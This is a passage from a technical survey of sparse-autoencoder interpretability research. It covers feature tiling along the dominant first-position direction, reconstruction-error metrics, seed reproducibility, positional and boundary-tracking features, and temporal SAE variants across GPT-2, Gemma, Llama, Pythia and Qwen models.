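$$30\,(0.5,\ 0.87) + 30\,(0.5,\ -0.87) = (30,\ 0)$$

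The vertical parts cancel. A pair at any other angle $\theta$ below 90° also works, with activations of $30/(2\cos\theta)$. All these solutions have zero error and stay well within a budget of 64 active features, so they have the same loss.

In three dimensions, two SAEs can produce identical reconstructions with no features in common. One uses the pair above, and the other uses $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, 0, -0.87)$. The cosine between any feature of the first SAE and any feature of the second is 0.25. Delisle and Tan prove more generally that if activations vary only along PC1, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly, and some pairs of these SAEs have active features with cosines arbitrarily close to zero.

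Real activations also vary in other directions, which leaves less freedom. Delisle and Tan retrained a group of PC1-aligned features from 40 random starts across eight models, keeping the rest of each dictionary fixed. None of the new groups came within 1% of the original group's error after the same amount of further training. The tiles in a trained dictionary are evidently adapted to the features around them, so the claim that many solutions are equally good is exactly true only in the idealized case.

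The SAEs' initialization probably also encourages tiling. Delisle and Tan draw the decoder directions at random and use the same directions for the encoder. For GPT-2, there are 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions. Given a vector along PC1, TopK selects the 64 features whose directions are closest to it. Their squared cosines with PC1 add up to about 0.49, so these features reconstruct about half of the vector before any training. Training then only has to strengthen a group that is already active. This is a calculation from the published settings, but it fits the number of tiles. In GPT-2, the median is 65 tiles with 64 active features per token and 35 tiles with 32. Halving or doubling the size of the dictionary leaves the number at 64 to 66. The number of tiles no longer matches at 128 active features, where the median is only about 70.

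### Which features are tiles, and what they cost

Delisle and Tan measure how closely a feature follows PC1 by the squared cosine between the two directions, which they call its alignment. Each feature in the 60° pair has an alignment of 0.25. To test whether a feature is reproducible, they train more SAEs from different random seeds and look for a decoder direction whose cosine with the feature's own is at least 0.7. The threshold comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which applies it more strictly, pairing the features of two SAEs one to one and requiring encoder and decoder to agree. By that standard, only 30% of the features in an SAE trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B recurred with a different seed.

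Features with an alignment below 0.01 recur at the normal rate for their dictionary, roughly half to two thirds. Tiles, which have intermediate alignment, recur much less often, at rates between 0% and 2.6%. Two tiles with an alignment of 0.1 that share only their PC1 component have a cosine of only 0.1, so they count as different features even though they help to reconstruct the same thing. A few dictionaries also contain one or two features with an alignment of at least 0.6, which Delisle and Tan call *canonical*, and these recur in every run. Five of the ten dictionaries have none.

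In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 features fire almost exclusively at the BOS token. The BOS vector is the same in every window, so the dictionary uses 62 features for a single vector. Only 3% of these features recur across seeds.

The tiles also fill nearly all of the 64 active-feature slots wherever a massive activation occurs. The next table gives the average number of active features with an alignment of at least 0.01.

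| Model | Share of tokens with very long vectors | Aligned features active at those tokens | Aligned features active at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 63.1 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 62.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 63.2 | 26.9 |

At the affected tokens, hardly any slots are left for features unrelated to PC1. Other tokens are affected less, because TopK gives every token its own 64 slots, which can't be used by another token. For ordinary tokens in GPT-2, the main effect is that about 65 of the 3,072 features are unavailable for anything else. In Qwen, PC1-aligned features also occupy 27 of the 64 slots at ordinary tokens. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations before training, the error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen but by only 1% to 5% in the other models they tested. With BatchTopK, slots can move between tokens, so large activations at the first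 position could in principle take slots from ordinary tokens.

### Why tiles look important

Researchers often rank features by *ablation*, setting one feature's activation to zero and measuring how much the language model's loss rises. Tiles rank very high by this measure. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features do not recur in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

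The two-dimensional example suggests a reason. Removing one feature of the 60° pair leaves $(15, -26)$ or $(15, 26)$, which has a large vertical component that the original vector lacked. At 80° each activation is 86, and removing one feature leaves a vertical error of 85. Removing both features leaves no vertical error. The damage from removing a tile may therefore be a poor guide to what that tile represents, because much of it comes from breaking a cancellation.

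Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that lies outside PC1, so that the reconstruction along PC1 stayed intact. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, and 71% as much in Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that the aligned features' contributions outside PC1 cancel one another. The squared lengths of the separate contributions added up to 1.9 times the squared length of their sum in Gemma-2-9B and 457 times in Qwen, whereas random groups of features showed no cancellation.

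At first sight, this conflicts with Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that unstable features matter little. They called a feature unstable if it recurred in at most 5% of the other runs and stable if it recurred in at least 95%. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. (The factor of four is meant to make up for the fact that unstable features fire less often.)

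The two results concern different groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues drew their unstable features at random from a dictionary of 16,384, so a few dozen tiles would be only a small part of the sample. Delisle and Tan's finding concerns features at the very top of the importance ranking. Over the whole dictionary, they too find a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, and in GPT-2 the 300 most important features recur more often than average. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs span much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. Tiling is an extreme case of this ambiguity, since the shared subspace is a single direction.

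Delisle and Tan ranked the features in the same GPT-2 dictionaries again, leaving the prediction made at the first position out of the loss. The share of top-50 features that recur rose from 5.5% to 70%. Much of the apparent importance of GPT-2's tiles therefore comes from the prediction of the second token in each window.

### What the reconstruction score hides

How far PC1 distorts the FVU depends on its share of the variance, because the total is a weighted average of the error fractions along PC1 and outside it:

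$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

If PC1 holds 90% of the variance, the content error is ten times the reported error. Delisle and Tan checked the approximation on nine models and found it accurate to within 0.2%.

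| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Their total FVU is 180 times lower than that of the Gemma SAEs, but their content FVU is higher.

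Total FVU depends on window length because PC1's share does. The released Pythia-160M SAE has a total FVU of 0.024 on 128-token windows, 0.063 on 512-token windows and 0.119 on 2,049-token windows, so it explains 97.6% of the variance on the shortest windows and 88.1% on the longest. Its content FVU changes little, at 0.194, 0.189 and 0.178. Comparing two SAEs by total FVU therefore means little unless both scores come from windows of the same length and include the same positions.

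### Does a different training objective help?

If tiling arises because activation sizes cost nothing, a penalty on those sizes should reduce the ambiguity. In the two-dimensional example, the single aligned feature has a total activation of 30, while the 60° pair has a total of 60. More generally, when the feature directions have unit length, any exact reconstruction satisfies

$$\|x\|_2 \le \sum_j z_j$$

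with equality only if every active feature points exactly along $x$. An L1 penalty is therefore lowest for the aligned solution.

Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2. At its strongest setting, the share of top-50 features that recur in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features barely changed (64.0 to 63.5), and content FVU stayed at 0.139.

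This explanation does not entirely fit the results. The number of features with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to 1,307, but it should have fallen if the penalty simply replaced groups of tiles with one aligned feature. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred in other runs, compared with 3% before. The penalty therefore made them more reproducible but did not remove them. The method is also sensitive to the penalty strength and training setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, which used gradient clipping, the same strength left an average of 0.05 active features per token, and the SAE reconstructed essentially nothing.

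The comparison across types of SAE supports the same conclusion. JumpReLU SAEs set a feature's activation to zero when it is below that feature's threshold. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how large its activation is. The table gives the percentage of top-50 features that recur.

| Model | PC1 share | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
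| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

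ReLU with an L1 penalty is the only objective with high rates in every model. Paulo and Belrose similarly found that ReLU SAEs with L1 share more features across seeds than TopK SAEs do. But L1 raises reproducibility throughout the dictionary, so tiling cannot explain the whole difference. In GPT-2, the rate for all features is 78% with ReLU and L1, compared with 47% with TopK.

The Gated SAE results provide a more specific test. A Gated SAE's sparsity penalty acts on the gates and does not train the parameters that set only the activation sizes. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the activations themselves, the rate in GPT-2 rose from 11% to 98%. When a weaker version of the added penalty updated only the size parameters, the rate was 89%, and when it updated only the shared encoder, the rate was 10%. The added penalty therefore seems to raise the rate by controlling activation size.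 But Gated SAEs are also sensitive to tuning. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the coefficient of the ordinary gate penalty from 7 to 8 increased the rate from 15% to 77%.

L1 still has the drawback of shrinking feature activations. Gao and colleagues tested for this by freezing the decoder and the choice of active features, then searching for the activation sizes that minimize the squared error. On average, the best sizes were larger than the original sizes in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. Adding a small penalty to TopK may be a reasonable compromise, since it did not worsen reconstruction in GPT-2.

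Another option is to supply the aligned feature at the start. Delisle and Tan initialized one decoder direction along PC1 in ten GPT-2 SAEs and left it free to move during training. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and the rate for the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. But content FVU also rose, from 0.149 to 0.165, and the number of features in regular use fell from 2,864 to 2,106. Holding the direction fixed removed the last tile but made both side effects worse. The drop in regularly used features may explain the extra error, though the experiment does not establish that.

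None of these changes removes the positional signal. An L1 penalty or a better starting point can make the same features appear in every run, but those can still include features that fire at the first position.

### First and later positions in earlier SAEs

Signs of the problem had appeared by 2024, when Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active features in several GPT-2 SAEs and always found one for the first token position. Its activation there was usually between 14.6 and 14.8, as one would expect if the vector is nearly constant. The feature was also active at later tokens, about 30% of all tokens in total, but much more weakly and with no recognizable pattern. Gao and colleagues suspect those weaker activations are interference, meaning that other vectors happen to overlap slightly with the first-position direction. Some of the SAEs had two first-position features.

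Their SAEs train on vectors scaled to unit length, so the variance formula does not apply to them. A first-position vector counts no more than any other, but it still gets its own feature. One vector in 64 comes from the first position, and those vectors all point in nearly the same direction, which is enough to explain the feature. Scaling does largely remove the distortion of the reconstruction score. For one of these released GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU on the original activations but only 1.03 times on the scaled ones.

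Gao and colleagues also found that first-position vectors are by far the easiest to reconstruct relative to their size. But at the layers where these vectors are very long, replacing the activations with their reconstructions damages predictions more at the first position than elsewhere. They suspect this is because the large component plays a role in attention at later tokens and is cancelled at the last layer.

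The length of the first-position vector would explain the rest. At those layers, it is more than ten times as long as the others. If it is exactly ten times as long and its relative squared error is a tenth of the usual value, its absolute squared error is still ten times the usual value. After the model subtracts the massive activation, the vector is much shorter but the error remains. This would also fit the GPT-2 ranking experiment, in which much of the tiles' apparent importance came from the prediction at the first position.

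Beyond the first position, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction becomes harder further into the window. They suggest that later tokens have more active features because they have more context. A TopK SAE allows the same number of active latents for every token, so the error should grow. Window length would then affect an SAE's average error in a second way, separate from PC1. In the released Pythia-160M SAE, however, content FVU falls slightly as the windows get longer. The two results are hard to compare because Gao and colleagues looked only at the first 64 positions, and because content FVU divides the error by a variance that may itself change with window length.

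## Features that follow position in the window or distance from a boundary

The vectors that enter GPT-2's first layer are the simplest place to look for features that follow position beyond index zero. Each is the sum of a learned embedding for the token and a learned embedding for its window index. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, studied an SAE with 24,576 features trained on these vectors from 128-token windows. Their post is an informal note on a few days' work, but at this layer they could list every input the SAE can receive, which is impossible later in the model. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a 128-token window allows about 6.4 million combinations of token and index.

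Write $e_u$ for the embedding of token $u$, $p_i$ for the embedding of index $i$, and $w_j$ for the encoder weights of feature $j$. Before the ReLU, the feature's activation is

$$w_j^\top e_u + w_j^\top p_i + c_j$$

where $c_j$ collects the bias terms. The token and the index contribute separately, so a feature can in principle respond to one and ignore the other. Chughtai and Lau found that the features do divide in this way, into some that depend on the token and others that depend on the position. They don't expect such a clean division in later layers, because attention mixes the two kinds of information.

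To find the positional features, they averaged each feature's activation over all tokens at each index, and took the highest of these averages as the feature's score:

$$s_j = \max_i \; \operatorname{mean}_u f_j(u, i)$$

A feature that fires on every token at index 40 has a high activation there when averaged over the vocabulary, while a feature that fires on a single word averages almost zero. The scores fall steeply, and only about 50 features, or 0.2% of the dictionary, are positional.

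That is fewer features than there are positions. Embeddings of neighbouring indices are very similar, and the sparsity penalty discourages near-duplicate features, so most positional features cover a range of indices. The first few positions are an exception, because each has at least one dedicated feature and sometimes several. An attention sink can't be the cause, because no attention has taken place yet. An SAE for GPT-2 can therefore have a position-zero feature even where there is no massive activation, because the positional embedding at index zero is distinctive.

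Traces of the positional embeddings persist further into GPT-2. The embeddings lie roughly on a helix, and the average activation of SAE features rises and falls along the window, with about two cycles in most layers and four in layers 1 to 3. The pattern disappears when the positional embeddings are set to zero or shuffled, which ties it to the embeddings. This is a crude test, though, because either change also damages GPT-2's predictions and the SAE's reconstruction. The early layers may contain two sets of features in different subspaces, one of them positional, whose combination doubles the frequency, but this is speculation based on averages over features in a single small model.

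### Past the end of the training window

GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, but the SAE that Chughtai and Lau studied was trained only on positions 0 to 127. At later positions, its reconstruction error is larger than the error from guessing a random vector of similar norm.

This can happen because the activation includes the term $w_j^\top p_i$. For a feature that detects a particular token, training keeps this term from interfering at the 128 indices it covers, but $w_j^\top p_{500}$ is unconstrained and may be large enough to activate the feature on an unrelated token. One feature that is supposed to fire on arrows such as "->" also fires on the word fragment "leep" late in the input. The positional features fail too, because those for early indices activate at late ones and no feature exists for the correct position. Chughtai and Lau suspect that a little more training on longer inputs would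 repair the SAE. Starting the windows at random points would not help, because their indices would still end at 127.

It is less clear whether the same explanation applies to GPT-2's later layers. The vectors there are about ten times as long as those at the input, so the positional embedding itself makes up only a small part of what the SAE has to reconstruct.

Most current models use rotary position encodings, which rotate the queries and keys inside attention and add nothing to the residual stream, so an SAE for such a model never receives a positional embedding it wasn't trained on. Chughtai and Lau therefore expect less trouble past the training window, and they note that SAEs for Pythia, a rotary model, do not seem to fail in the same way.

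Results for Llama-3.1-8B, another rotary model, agree with this. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained a large collection of SAEs on 1,024-token windows and tested them on 166 long documents, each truncated to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. Some of this increase may come from the subject matter rather than the length, because the documents came from a benchmark for long texts and not from the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the training data activate more features in an SAE for the same model and often have a higher reconstruction error. One would therefore expect a modest rise in both numbers past the window simply because the input is unfamiliar.

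Even with rotary encoding, activations depend on position, because later tokens have more context. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, reports the reconstruction error at each position in the window, excluding special tokens. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error is close to zero at the first few tokens and then rises quickly. For the residual stream it keeps rising before levelling off, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2. For attention outputs it is almost flat after 100 tokens, and for MLP outputs it peaks near the tenth token and then falls slightly. *Gemma Scope* speculates that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs mostly process short phrases.

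The very low error at the start is expected. With a BOS token at index zero, the vector at index one depends only on the token there, so it can take at most one value per vocabulary item. Each further token multiplies the number of possible contexts. An SAE could reconstruct the earliest positions well by learning features for the most common tokens as they appear without context, and those features would reflect both content and position.

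### Distance from a sentence, a paragraph or the start of the input

Gemma 2 also uses rotary encoding, but SAEs trained on it still contain features that follow position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for them among the dense features (those active on more than 10% of tokens) in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 5,000 inputs of 1,024 tokens each through the model and projected each residual stream vector onto each dense feature's decoder direction. They then computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between this projection and the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the input. They classed a feature as position-tracking if $|\rho|$ exceeded 0.4.

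| Type of feature | Measured distance | Where it occurs | Example from layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-tracking | From the last full stop | Mainly before layer 10 | High at the start of sentences, especially topic sentences |
| Paragraph-tracking | From the last newline | Mainly before layer 10 | High at the start of paragraphs, and unaffected by extra newlines |
| Context-tracking | From the BOS token | Throughout the model | Follows position in the whole input |

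The cut-off is fairly lenient. At a rank correlation of 0.4, distance accounts for 16% of the variance in the ranks, so a feature just above the cut-off may mostly follow something else. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also deliberately measured the correlation for the feature's direction rather than its activation, since a direction may carry positional information even when the activation is below its threshold. But a user of the SAE sees only the activations, which may follow position less closely.

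When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues added newlines purely as formatting, the feature in the paragraph example still followed the original paragraphs, which gives some reason to think that the model represents more than punctuation. Sentences and paragraphs are still hard to separate, because newlines usually come after full stops, and features that correlate with distance from a sentence boundary tend to correlate with distance from a paragraph boundary too. A dense feature may also combine the two, because when several features are active together most of the time, many different mixtures of them reconstruct the activations equally well.

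Representing both ends of one of these directions takes two dictionary features that point opposite ways, because SAE activations cannot be negative. Most dense features come in such pairs. Dense features also use up a slot at many more tokens than a feature for a rare topic does, because they fire so often.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense features reflect the activations or are a side effect of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. If dense features were a side effect of training, new ones should have appeared in other directions, but the SAE learned almost none at either of two dictionary sizes. A control SAE, trained after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, still learned many dense features.

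This is good evidence that the activations at layer 25 contain a dense subspace, but weaker evidence about position. The experiment removed all dense features together, including those that promote words with a certain first letter or regulate how confident the predictions are. The features that track sentences and paragraphs occur mainly before layer 10, where the retraining experiment was not run. The experiment also could not have distinguished an effect of the text from an effect of cutting it into windows, because both are present in the activations before they reach any SAE.

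Line breaks provide more direct evidence that models track boundaries. In text wrapped at a fixed width, predicting the next newline requires a count of the characters in the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along a curve in activation space. Sparse features each cover part of the curve, much as the positional features in GPT-2 each cover a range of indices. Attention heads then transform the curve to estimate the distance to the line boundary.

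*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* adds a causal test on a small transformer trained to predict line breaks in synthetic text. Deleting the subspace that holds the character count has no effect early in training, but once the curve has formed, the same deletion worsens the loss and suppresses the predicted line breaks. This shows that the model uses its distance from a text boundary, although that was the only task it was trained to do.

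The geometry may not generalize to every kind of count. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and numeric size. They found similar curves, with features covering successive parts, only for quantities that can be read from the token itself. Quantities that require combining information from several positions had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. Distance from the start of a sentence also depends on earlier tokens, so a model may track it without having a similar family of features for it.

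### When a cut coincides with a text boundary

Mendoza-Smith describes one SAE feature as firing at sentence-initial positions. He classifies it as positional because it fires on many different tokens but at few positions. The example tokens include "Every" in "Every industry has its", "Ser" in "Serum alpha-" and "Fred" in "Frederick", each the first token of its sample text. Since his windows keep only the beginning of each document, these tokens open a sentence, a document and a window at once, so the start of a window can easily be confused with a boundary in the text.

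A sentence-opening feature should also fire on later sentences in the same window. The low variety of positions suggests that this one rarely does, so the description "sentence-initial" is probably too broad. An ordinary SAE trained on the same data has an almost identical feature, but this does not show what the feature responds to, because the same coincidence was present in that SAE's training data.

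Packed windows separate the boundaries better, but a cut in the middle of a sentence leaves the rest of that sentence without a visible start. How many tokens this affects depends on the window length. Suppose sentences have 25 tokens, paragraphs have 100, and cuts fall at random.

| Window length | Tokens before the first visible sentence start | Tokens before the first visible paragraph start |
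|---|---|---|
| 128 | 9% | 39% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 5% |

For these tokens, the model can compute distance only from the cut. If the pipeline cuts a wrapped text 45 characters into a line, those characters are missing from the input, so the model's estimate of the current line's length should be 45 too low until the next newline. The model may then represent a genuine quantity with a value that the cut made wrong.

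Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used 1,024-token inputs, which mostly avoid this problem for sentences and paragraphs. But their context-tracking features follow window index by definition, and correlations alone are not enough to tell whether such a feature would follow the text or the window position if the same passage appeared at a different index.

### Real variables or wasted capacity

Researchers disagree about whether position features belong in a dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues say they do. A model needs information about how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop, so it makes sense to keep that information in a fixed direction at every token. They object to extra loss terms meant to eliminate dense features, because such terms may eliminate real information too.

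Others point to the limited number of features an SAE can use at each token. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, argue that training on individual tokens rewards an SAE for capturing details of wording and formatting, which compete with meaning for those few features. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, make a similar criticism, citing a Gemma Scope feature for "The" at the start of a sentence. They think the language model represents deeper meaning but that the SAE's design favours shallow patterns.

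Both sides can be right, since a feature can describe the activations accurately and still be of no interest to someone studying topics. "Artefact" can also mean several things. If it means that the signal is absent from the activations, the label is wrong for nearly all the features discussed here. GPT-2's input includes positional embeddings by design, and the long first-position vectors are easy to measure without an SAE.

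The evidence that models use these signals is uneven. The deletion experiment on line breaks shows that one small model relies on a character count, and Delisle and Tan's deletion of PC1 shows that several models rely on the large first-position signal. For the sentence- and paragraph-tracking features in Gemma 2, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues report correlations and examples but do not report deleting those features specifically. The model probably uses them, but the experiments do not yet establish that it does.

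The argument that a feature is an artefact is most convincing when it concerns how often the feature's signal appears in the training data. An 8,192-token document has one first position, but cutting it into 128-token windows gives it 64. The model's response to missing context is genuine each time, but it appears in the SAE's training data 64 times as often as it would if the document were uncut. The cutting also leaves out whatever the model does at positions beyond index 127. Sentence starts are different because the text itself determines how often they occur.

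Nor does a feature's failure to recur in a second training run count against the signal it reconstructs, as the tiles for PC1 show.

The case for real model variables is strongest for features that track distance from a boundary in the text. Position-zero features are better understood as accurate descriptions of a situation that the pipeline made much too common. GPT-2's features for ranges of position indices fall in between, because they describe something that is always present in the model, but only for the part of its input range that the training windows covered.

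### Treating tokens as independent draws

A more general criticism is that a standard SAE treats the vectors in a window as if someone had drawn them separately at random. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, derive this from the loss. One can view training an SAE as finding the most probable feature activations given the data, with the sparsity penalty $R$ expressing what the SAE assumes about those activations in advance. Since the loss adds up a separate penalty for each token, the assumed probability is a product:

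$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp(-\lambda R(z_t))$$

(Their version also includes a factor for constraints specific to each type of SAE.) No term connects $z_t$ with $z_{t+1}$, so the assumption makes tokens independent. Every token also has the same term, so the number of active features should follow the same distribution at the start of the window as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues find that neither assumption fits Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, a measure of how many coordinates are needed to describe them locally, grows steadily along the window. The vectors of the preceding 500 tokens together account for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's vector. Any 500 directions would capture some of that variance. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, they would capture 22% if the variance were spread evenly.

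Encoding each token independently causes a problem for features that describe whole passages. A feature for "this text is in English" applies equally at every token of an English passage, so an SAE with an L1 penalty is penalized for activating it at each one. The SAE may instead activate the feature only where doing so reduces the error by more than the penalty. The feature then turns on and off within a passage for no reason that a reader could find in the text.

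This argument is limited because a trained SAE need not satisfy an assumption in its loss, and each vector already contains information from its context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that after a standard SAE feature fires, later vectors continue to point more than usual in its direction. This persistence lasts longer in ordinary documents than in artificial ones that join sentences from different documents. Adding a contribution from past feature activations also reduces the SAE's error on later tokens, but only when those activations come from the true preceding text. Standard SAEs therefore retain some continuity but do not fully use it.

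For position features, the assumption that all tokens follow the same distribution seems to matter more than the assumption that they are independent. Vectors at indices 0, 1 and 500 have very different distributions, yet TopK activates the same number of features for each. That number is far too high for a BOS vector that never changes and perhaps too low for a token late in a long document. Making neighbouring features agree does not correct this.

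### What temporal SAEs change

Two methods go by the name of temporal SAE, and they work quite differently. Bhalla and colleagues change the loss. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content, such as topic, and train those to reconstruct as much of the vector as they can, while the full dictionary reconstructs the vector too. A further term encourages the high-level activations $z_t$ to resemble those of the previous token. For text $i$ in a batch, half of that term is

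$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, and the other half makes the same comparison in reverse. The term is low when a token's features are closer to those of its own predecessor than to those from other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, the high-level features could satisfy the loss by never changing. Training shuffles pairs of adjacent vectors instead of single vectors.

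In Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs explain 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK, and their high-level features change more smoothly from token to token. Simple classifiers using a few features also identify a question's topic more accurately. The choice of pairs affects what the features represent. In Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one from the same context, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy in identifying which text a token came from by 11 percentage points and lowered accuracy for parts of speech by 10.

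Bhalla and colleagues also ran the method on unrelated texts joined end to end. The active features mostly changed where one text ended and the next began, but some stayed active in the next text. The researchers suggest that the model retains the earlier context. If so, a boundary-aligned feature may be weaker at a document start inside a packed window than at a start with no text before it.

Lubana and colleagues change the architecture instead. (An earlier version, *Priors in Time* (2025), calls the method Temporal Feature Analysis, which avoids the confusion.) They split each vector into a part that an attention layer predicts from earlier vectors and a new part that a standard sparse encoder reconstructs from the remainder:

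$$x_t \approx D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

Only the new part $z_{n,t}$ has to be sparse. The reconstruction error is about the same as for BatchTopK, and the predictable part makes up roughly 75% to 80% of the reconstruction's length. Its similarity to the slowly changing component of the activations is 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs.

Luo and colleagues criticize both methods for deciding in advance which part of the SAE carries the slow information. In their Persistent SAE, every feature instead has its own learned coefficient $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its previous state $h_j$ it keeps:

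$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's sparse activation at the current token, and the decoder reconstructs the vector from the states. Most features are fast, but a few are slow and accumulate information about the context. The comparison with standard SAEs is slightly uneven because more states than activations are nonzero. When Luo and colleagues restricted the decoder to 20 entries per token, the same number the baselines use, reconstruction quality stayed within the range of standard SAEs.

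Wang, Yang and colleagues train SAEs on the average vector of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. Under a strict test, 34.8% of sampled features had a consistent meaning that a surface pattern could not explain, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. In another version, the SAE predicts the average vector of the neighbouring chunk, which favours information that the two chunks share.

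None of these changes removes the effect of where a window starts, and some introduce new effects. The consequences below follow from the definitions and have not been measured here.

- In the method of Bhalla and colleagues, a pair may contain the vector from index zero. Those vectors are nearly identical across texts in models with a strong sink, so the loss asks the SAE to match each to its own text with almost nothing to go on. Leaving such pairs out would avoid this.
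- In the method of Lubana and colleagues, the first token has no earlier vectors to predict it from. The new part therefore has to reconstruct the whole vector, even though it is the most predictable one in the window.
- A Persistent SAE starts every window with all its states at zero. If a feature has a constant activation $a$ from the first token on, its state after $n$ tokens is $(1-\lambda^n)a$. For $\lambda = 0.999$, the highest value allowed, it reaches only 23% of $a$ by the end of a 256-token window, so the slowest features depend heavily on window index.
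- Wang, Yang and colleagues process each chunk separately and restart its position indices, which gives every chunk its own first position. If that vector is displaced by a distance $M$ and the average includes it, the chunk's average shifts by $M/L$, where $L$ is the chunk length. The shift is 16 times as large for 32 tokens as for 512, so an SAE could learn a feature for chunk length.

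## How to tell a position feature from a content feature

A made-up example can help compare the tests a researcher could run on a real feature. Suppose an SAE feature fires 1,000 times in 1,000 windows of 128 tokens, taken from packed text without BOS tokens. Of those firings, 900 are at index zero, with an activation of about 30, and the other 100 are at scattered positions, with an activation of about 2. The tests that take the least compute need only a record of activations. The more informative ones run the language model again on altered input.

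### Where the feature fires

Let $n_j(i)$ be the number of times that feature $j$ fires at index $i$. Its firing share at that index is

$$q_j(i) = \frac{n_j(i)}{\sum_k n_j(k)}$$

In windows of length $L$, a feature that doesn't depend on position has about $1/L$ of its firings at each index. If the imaginary feature were like this, it would fire about 8 times at index zero, but it fires 115 times as often.

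The expected share is $1/L$ only if every window is full. In one of Delisle and Tan's evaluations of GPT-2, 128 passages with a limit of 128 tokens contained only 9,811 tokens, so index zero held 1.3% of the tokens instead of 0.8%. Comparing $q_j(i)$ with the actual share of tokens at each index is safer.

Padding can cause a worse mistake. When Delisle and Tan left out array position zero in Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share of the variance fell only from 76.5% to 66.7%, but leaving out special tokens as well brought it down to 14.9%. With a limit of 512 tokens, leaving out array position zero changed nothing, probably because left padding puts the BOS token of a short passage further along the array. The position index should therefore count from the first real token.

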